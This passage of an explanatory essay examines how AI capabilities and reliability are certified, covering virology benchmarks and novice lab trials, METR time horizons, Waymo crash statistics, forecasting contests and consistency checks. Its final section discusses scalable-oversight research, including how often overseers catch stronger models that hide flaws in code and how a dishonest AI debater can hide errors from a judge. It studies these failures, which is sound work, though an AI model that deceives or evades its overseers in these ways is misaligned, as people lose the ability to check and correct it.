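Three days earlier the NSA, the US agency responsible for both breaking and protecting codes, and two other federal bodies had confirmed in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The most direct confirmation came from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who said that the discovery "is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse would not name the algorithms either.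 His agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, so the two governments' confirmations may not be fully independent.

NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said that it had assessed the results reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its newer standards, but the security researcher Christopher Soghoian thinks this refers to different work, which Anthropic had published on 30 November. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) also complains that, as he understands it, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy, so everyone else has to work from fragments of information. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak.

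There is fairly good evidence that the weaknesses exist. Two competing companies found them, and two governments have confirmed a discovery. Both companies have also brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, which they are unlikely to have done for publicity alone. The public evidence about the severity of the weaknesses is much poorer. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the threat because the messages seemed mixed.

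So far, the episode establishes very little about what AI can do, because the companies credit the discovery to researchers who were testing models and do not explain how much the models did by themselves. With HAWK, by contrast, readers could examine the hours, the cost and the supervisor's role.

A company can sometimes demonstrate an attack without disclosing how it works. Independent cryptographers could generate a new key, keep the secret part to themselves and ask the company to forge a signature for that key. Success would be very hard to fake. But the exercise would reveal to everyone involved which algorithm was vulnerable, and it would not work for a weakness that makes an attack easier in theory but still too slow to carry out.

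### Biology: answering questions and working in a laboratory

Letting people make a biological weapon would be an unsafe way to certify that a model helps them do it, so researchers have to use substitutes. Two of the best-known substitutes seem to give opposite results.

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, consists of questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment or what to do next. SecureBio, which developed the test, describes in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* how 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions based on their own work. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio discarded those that non-experts could answer by searching the web, leaving 322.

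Each virologist answered only questions matched to their own stated areas of expertise, which made the human baseline unusually demanding in that respect. The virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

A score of 22% makes the experts look worse than they were. Each question comes with several statements, and a participant has to identify exactly which ones are true to get any credit. If there are five statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 75% of the time, independently, the chance of getting the whole question right is

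0.75⁵ = 0.24

For someone who is right 85% of the time, it is 0.44. So a gap of ten percentage points in judging single statements would produce roughly the difference between the virologists and o3. The model still did better on this test, but its advice was not necessarily twice as good.

The reference standard is also a consensus among a few virologists, not the outcome of an experiment. SecureBio suggests that the models did well because they had learned the field's combined opinion, which individual experts were surprisingly poor at guessing. CheXNet may have had the same advantage over radiologists when other radiologists served as the judges. SecureBio also found a few questions on which several models consistently disagreed with the official answer, and asks how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard.

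Developers still use the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) places the model Beam among the highest scorers. This comparison uses only the questions that don't require an image, on which experts scored 21.1%. The report adds that the test measures knowledge relevant to risk, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

A randomised trial came closer to testing that ability. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The participants had to work out for themselves how to complete harmless tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models, including o3, with some of their safeguards switched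 off. The staff assessing the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Access to a model that had outscored 94% of virologists on a written test made no measurable difference to whether novices could complete the tasks.

This result is only somewhat reassuring. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed, but so few in either group did that the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI making novices much less successful or more than twice as successful.

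A trial meant to certify that a model is safe would need a non-inferiority design like MASAI's, with a limit on the acceptable increase in novices' success. Hong and colleagues designed their trial to detect a benefit from AI. It didn't detect one, and they don't present that result as proof of safety.

Their other measurements suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked. After the trial, they combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Many participants may have used the models badly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

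Zhang and colleagues ran a comparison that falls between the two. Their novices worked on written and computer-based biology problems for up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. Yet the models often did better alone than the novices did with them, presumably because the novices ignored good answers or asked poor questions. The study had only 57 participants, but the confidence interval for the accuracy ratio, from 2.6 to 6.9, is entirely above 1.

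| Test | Comparison | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | o3 against virologists | 43.8% v. 22.1% | Advice on laboratory problems |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices with and without AI | 4.2 times as accurate with AI | Solving biology problems on a computer |
| Hong and colleagues | Novices with and without AI | 5.2% v. 6.6% completed the core tasks | Carrying out laboratory work |

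These results are consistent with one another. In 2025, AI could already give novices much better answers, but good answers were only part of what they needed in the lab. None of the three results shows what a trained biologist could do with AI, or what a novice could do with the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

### AI research: measuring tasks by how long they take people

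Developers also watch for models that can do AI research, because such models could speed up development of their own successors. The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

METR first pays people with relevant skills to complete tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a task takes a person, the model's chance of success is roughly

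p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The number h is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The clock measures the people, so a model with a horizon of ten hours might finish a ten-hour task in 20 minutes.

Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most work. In the 2025 results, the tasks that a model completed 80% of the time were about a fifth as long as those it completed half the time. On the same curve, a model that completes half of ten-hour tasks would complete 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 50-hour tasks.

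Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In February 2026 METR estimated a horizon of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. If the 50-minute figure is exact, that interval implies that the horizon doubled every seven or eight weeks at the fastest, and every four months at the slowest, during the year.

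The interval is so wide because METR had few tasks long enough for the model to fail, and METR called the estimate extremely noisy. The test was close to its ceiling, which is a particular problem for a measure meant to give early warning. Considerably stronger models have appeared since, and measuring them properly requires tasks that take people weeks. Paying several experts to do each task is slow and expensive, so the human baseline may now be harder to obtain than the machine's score.

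The people METR times are skilled professionals, but they are usually new to the program they are working on. On some problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor ten hours could take someone who knows the code one hour, so a model with a ten-hour horizon would not necessarily replace a day's work by an experienced employee. METR also calculates a task's length from successful attempts only, which probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are.

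An earlier METR test, *RE-Bench* (2024), directly compared models with human experts on seven machine-learning research problems. The best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts with two hours for each problem, but half as high with 32 hours. Those models are now very old, but the results show why a claim about AI research has to specify the time allowed. Both tests use problems with a clear goal and an automatic score, whereas researchers spend much of their time deciding which problems are worth solving.

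### Which people to use as a baseline

Wei, Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025) and concluded that the usual methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support reliable comparisons between people and AI. They drew up a checklist for researchers on designing a baseline, recruiting people, running the test and reporting the results.

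*ABC-Bench* used a more careful baseline. It recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of laboratory work in molecular biology or cloning, and two years of programming. Each had up to five hours for a task and earned $200 for finishing it. *ABC-Bench* checked that nobody used AI by examining screenshots of the participants' work and comparing their answers with those of AI models. The pay was far higher than some *SuperGLUE* participants received, but a fixed fee per task rewards speed rather than accuracy.

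A demanding baseline makes a claim of superhuman performance more credible, but it can understate danger. A model that loses to the best virologists could still be far better at virology than the people most likely to misuse it. For misuse, it is more useful to compare people who have the model with similar people who don't, as Hong and Zhang and their colleagues did. For AI research, the more useful comparison would be between the model and the developer's own staff, because the concern is whether the model can do their work.

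### Who judges

Outsiders who can use only the public version of a model will struggle to certify that it lacks an ability. They may not be able to switch off its safeguards, afford thousands of attempts or see what it did inside the company that developed it. Developers have therefore begun to give some outside evaluators more access.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to what its own employees have. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right, because METR is there by agreement and a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

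OpenAI followed in November with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It explained in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that each would work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but that OpenAI could redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Delay matters more here than in most research, because if assessors find a dangerous ability before a release, a report published three months after the release is too late for anyone outside the company to object beforehand.

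These arrangements make a finding of "no dangerous ability" much more believable than a company's own word, because the assessors can see how hard the company tried to elicit such an ability. They also give a few organisations a lot of influence. METR works inside both companies and designed the best-known measure of their models' progress, so a flaw in its methods could affect the assessment of both.

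The US government has asked for auditors as well. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month, under a voluntary accord they signed at the White House in September. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January, so the auditors may start work before they know what to check.

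Under an agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so, which gave OpenAI a reason to want an early yes and Microsoft a reason to resist one. These opposing interests could have led to a thorough argument, as they do when a team leader and the coordinators discuss a student's marks at the Mathematical Olympiad. But the announcement did not say who would sit on the panel or what test they would apply. In April 2026 the companies changed the terms so that the payments continue until 2030 whatever progress OpenAI makes.

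## Certifying reliability when errors are rare or no human can check the answer

Reliability is harder to prove than capability. One working cyberattack proves that a model can carry out an attack, but the evidence that a machine is reliable consists mostly of failures that didn't happen. A driverless car that goes a million miles without killing anyone may be very safe, but human drivers usually cover that distance without a death too. For other tasks, such as forecasting events in 2050, testers have no right answer to compare with the machine's.

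### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a machine fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. A system needs three million correct answers in a row to show an error rate below one in a million.

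Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers had caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing that a car is at least as safe takes

3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 580 million.

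Showing that a car is slightly safer than human drivers takes much longer. If its true death rate were 20% below the human rate, it would have to drive about 7 billion miles before a typical result ruled out the two rates being equal. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars went on sale.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that nobody puts a car on the road without good reasons to think it is safe, and that those reasons should count too. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that their car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate, and think that otherwise it is twice the human rate. A safe car would have a 90% chance of driving 100 million miles without a death, and a dangerous one would have an 11% chance. If the car drives that far without a death, the engineers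 should be almost 99% sure that it is safe. If they had started at 50%, they would reach only 89%. The objection is right, but the result then depends on how good the earlier evidence was, which outsiders may find hard to judge.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, a robotaxi company that belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, has now driven almost exactly the distance in that calculation. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes these comparisons with human drivers:

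| Type of crash | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | −95% |

The last row corresponds to about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Even with so few crashes, the 95% confidence interval runs from 85% to 99% fewer crashes. Waymo leaves out cases for which it couldn't obtain a police report, and counting ten such cases would lower the reduction to 78%.

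The human baseline comes from police crash records and official estimates of the distance people drive in the same counties. It covers passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. Because busy districts have more crashes, Waymo gives more weight to the human crash rate in the areas where its own cars drive most. For human drivers, it also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with the number of human crashes would make people look almost twice as safe as they are.

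Waymo assumes that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so it raises the human injury rate to include them. The 32% is a national estimate, and the true share may differ between cities. But even without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, nearly four times Waymo's.

The choice of city matters more, mostly because the human baseline varies so much. The human injury rate in the comparison is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates in the two cities are similar. Waymo's rate is therefore 90% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 71% lower in Phoenix.

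Waymo chose the measures and its staff helped write the papers behind the method, although journals reviewed the papers and the data are public. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, provides a useful outside check. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside entering a car park, then judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 for Waymo's driverless cars, 68% fewer than people would have had over the same distance. The difference would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 136 more Waymo crashes.

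IIHS found that Waymo had a smaller advantage in San Francisco, where its crash rate was 35% lower than that of human drivers. In Austin, its rate was 4% higher, but the sample was small. These figures include crashes that only damaged property. Across all four cities, IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's figure. The institute could not assess other companies because they don't disclose how far their cars drive, and it considers the federal reporting system too poor to monitor a large expansion.

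### What the crash data can and cannot settle

The evidence is strongest for common crashes on city streets. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles where people would have had 404. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians where people would have had 93. The advantage was much smaller for rear-end injury crashes, where Waymo's cars had 88 and people would have had 169. Those 88 crashes made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The counts include crashes regardless of fault, so they don't show how often another driver hit a Waymo from behind.

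For head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, the figures are 9 and 13, too close to rule out chance. Waymo has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison, and its main cities get hardly any snow. The baseline also can't be adjusted for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night.

It is also unsettled whether Waymo's death rate is lower than that of human drivers. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately and accepts that it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. If there had been no deaths in its 271.3 million miles, the upper bound on its death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, just above the national human rate from 2013. If the three serious crashes had each killed one person, the bound would be about 2.9. The national rate is also a poor baseline because it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo instead simulated fatal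 crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on the company's simulation being accurate.

The calculation assumes a constant failure rate, but the record pools many versions of the software. An update could introduce a fault into every car at once, so miles driven on older versions are weaker evidence about the current one.

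Some harms never enter the crash data. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* describes a report that a driverless car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Crash rates don't measure how often such delays occur or how much harm they do.

All these comparisons are with the average for all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That baseline is sensible for deciding whether robotaxis make the streets safer, but beating it doesn't show that the cars are superhuman, because an attentive, experienced driver would also do better than average. Researchers can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The nearest available evidence is from insurance claims across 25 million miles, where Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people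 driving recent models. Newer cars are therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but the data don't separate good drivers from bad ones.

### Forecasts that events will score

Forecasting contests are good blind tests because the answers, such as next month's petrol price, become known only after contestants submit their forecasts, so no model can have memorised them. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has run contests between AI systems ("bots") and professional forecasters since 2024.

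*FutureEval Spring Results* describes how Metaculus compared bots with professional forecasters in early 2026. The bots answered 297 scored questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and ten professionals answered a random third of them. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, but the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten best bots using only the questions the professionals had not answered, so luck on the shared questions could not affect which bots it chose. It then combined each group's forecasts, taking the median for yes-or-no questions, and compared the two groups.

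If the bots gave probability b to what actually happened and the professionals gave it h, the bots' score is

100 × ln(b/h)

If the bots gave a 70% probability to the outcome that occurred and the professionals gave it 60%, the bots score about 15 points. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Contest | Bot team's average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
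| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest result, in which the bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, a tiny gap. The bots would get the same score by giving 59.8% to outcomes to which the professionals gave 60%. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large 94% of the time.

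That doesn't prove the teams are equal. As in the Swedish mammography trial, a claim of "no worse" needs a margin fixed in advance, and Metaculus set none. The confidence interval for the spring score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots would have passed with a margin of 5 points and failed with a margin of 4.

The result also applies only to a carefully selected team. All 274 bots together scored −12.08 in the summer. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot. The best human forecasters may still be better than the best single AI system, though some of that ranking could be luck because it covers only one season.

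The Metaculus Cup, which anyone can enter, seems to support a stronger claim. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) cites it as a contest in which AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people. On 20 August 2026, before the summer Cup had finished, a bot led and bots held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). A year earlier, the best bot had come eighth out of 549. Ben Wilson of Metaculus urged caution about the earlier result because the contest had only 60 questions and most entrants were amateurs (Guild of Scientific Troubadours, *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes*, 2025). *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* puts the usual number of questions at about fifty and notes that luck plays a large part.

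Many entrants also answer only a few questions, which makes a bot's rank easy to misread. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a bot that came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. Only 54 entrants had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot was also 33rd among those, in the bottom half.

Expert opinion on whether bots can forecast as well as people has shifted, though many of the experts have a stake in the answer. De Neufville, who works with a company that makes one of the bots, now writes that they are close to human performance, after denying it a year earlier. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that in the company's work for clients, AI has not equalled its "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. The company sells their forecasts and admits that its sample is small.

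The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports results from a separate test. Some of the test's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and entrants can see the market price. *The copier line* reports that 442 of 527 entrants did worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A program could therefore do very well on these questions by copying the price, without any forecasting skill.

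If the best human and machine forecasters now perform equally well, both may be near a limit. Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian reprint of an article from The Economist, raises the question of whether there are limits to prediction that neither people nor AI can pass. Near such a limit, contest scores would reach a ceiling, as they may have in CASP for single proteins, and adding more questions would reveal only small differences between forecasters.

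### Why long-range forecasts escape the method

All the questions in the spring contest were due to resolve between January and May. A forecast about 2036 cannot be scored until then, and the model that made it will be long out of use. Testing a series of ten-year forecasts would take decades.

Forecasting success over a few months may not carry over to longer periods. Metaculus instructs its bots to give extra weight to the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". Two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions in the spring resolved as "no". Favoring the status quo works much better for questions about next month than for questions about the next 20 years.

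Alexander reports that forecasters have underestimated AI every year. He recalls that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by the end of the year. AI then solved one. A single miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but underestimates every year are harder to put down to luck.

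Researchers can also ask a model about past events while hiding later news. They can check its predictions immediately because the outcomes are known, but the model may have learned those outcomes in training, which is another case of contamination.

Policy questions raise a different problem. Someone might ask how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win an election, and how likely it is if they lose, but only one of those forecasts can ever be scored. Even the scored forecast may not reveal cause and effect, because an already weak economy could both help a party win and lead to a crash. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get around this with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens in both versions. The game can test whether AI understands such questions, but not whether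 it knows enough about the real economy to answer them.

### Checking answers against each other

Testers who don't know the right answer can still look for answers that can't all be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr developed this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). In their tests, a chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions, and the language model GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get worse over time, which is impossible. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after they added a crime to the defendant's record.

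Probabilities are especially easy to check. Suppose exactly one of three parties will win an election, and a forecaster gives them these chances:

| Party | Forecast | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 41% |
| B | 40% | 36% |
| C | 25% | 23% |
| Total | 110% | 100% |

The original forecasts of 45%, 40% and 25% add up to 110%, but the three chances must add up to 100%, so at least one forecast is wrong. If the forecaster treats them as fair prices for tickets that pay $100 if a given party wins, it will spend $110 on one ticket for each party and get back exactly $100, whoever wins. The errors must therefore total at least 10 percentage points, though the check can't show which forecast is wrong.

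Dividing each number by 1.1 makes the forecasts add up to 100%, but it adds no information about the election. Party C's true chance might be 60%. A program that always gave each of three parties a one-third chance would pass this check every time without using any information about politics. Passing a consistency check therefore cannot certify that a forecaster is reliable, although failing one can refute the claim.

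The same method can test forecasts that may never get a score. If a model gives the Democrats a 50% chance of winning, and puts the chance of a recession at 50% if they win and 30% if they lose, its overall chance of a recession must be

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 40%

A model that separately answers 25% has made a mistake, and testers can find it before anyone votes.

Paleka and colleagues (2024) found in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that models with more consistent forecasts tended to be more accurate when the events resolved. Consistency is therefore a useful early sign of accuracy on long-range questions. But the link could weaken if developers train models to pass the checks, because rescaling answers to make them consistent is much easier than learning more about the world.

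### Helping a weaker judge

A program as weak as Crafty could rank chess champions because it had thousands of moves to examine. Someone deciding whether to trust a single answer from a superhuman system has no such sample, but another AI system could help them decide.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a way to judge answers that no human can check directly in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems defend different answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner. Suppose they disagree about the sum of a million numbers, which the judge has no time to add up. The system with the wrong total has to state a total for each half of the list. If the two totals don't add up to its overall figure, the judge can see the mistake. If they do, at least one of them must be wrong, and the opponent points to it. The process repeats on that half. After about 20 rounds, the systems are arguing about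 a single number, which the judge can look up.

Most questions don't break down so neatly, so researchers have tested debate by keeping information from the judge. In an experiment by Khan and colleagues (2024), judges chose between two answers to a question about a story they couldn't read, while the debaters could quote from it. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88%, and that of weaker language models from 48% to 76%. However, these judges lacked only the text, and a judge who can't understand the arguments may have more trouble.

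Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people who already had opinions about COVID-19 to judge claims about it after hearing either a single AI adviser or two on opposite sides. Debate improved accuracy by about 10% overall compared with a single adviser. The gain was 15.2% for people with mainstream views and much smaller for sceptics, who were the most likely to start out wrong.

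Debate also gets harder as the gap in ability grows. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models of different strengths play games in which one side tries to oversee or catch the other. From the results, they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 Elo points stronger than the overseer:

| Game | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
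| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a deliberately hidden flaw in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate did much better than the other methods, but its overseer still failed almost half the time, which is too often to certify that a system is safe. Because the estimates come from particular games and models, the exact rates are less certain than the finding that oversight weakens as the capability gap widens.

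An AI critic that points out mistakes to a human reviewer is a simpler form of help. McAleese and colleagues (2024), at OpenAI, trained one to review computer code. For naturally occurring mistakes, reviewers preferred its criticism to that of human experts 63% of the time. The critic also reported faults that didn't exist, so the reviewer still had to check its claims. Checking is practical when a short test can reproduce the bug, but not when nobody can test the claim.

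A dishonest debater can give a long argument with a flaw that the honest side can't locate. The honest side may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to show the judge why. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes rules under which an honest system can win without needing far more computing power than its opponent. The proof assumes that small errors in estimating the individual steps won't change the conclusion. Someone would still have to establish that this assumption holds for a question that no human can answer.
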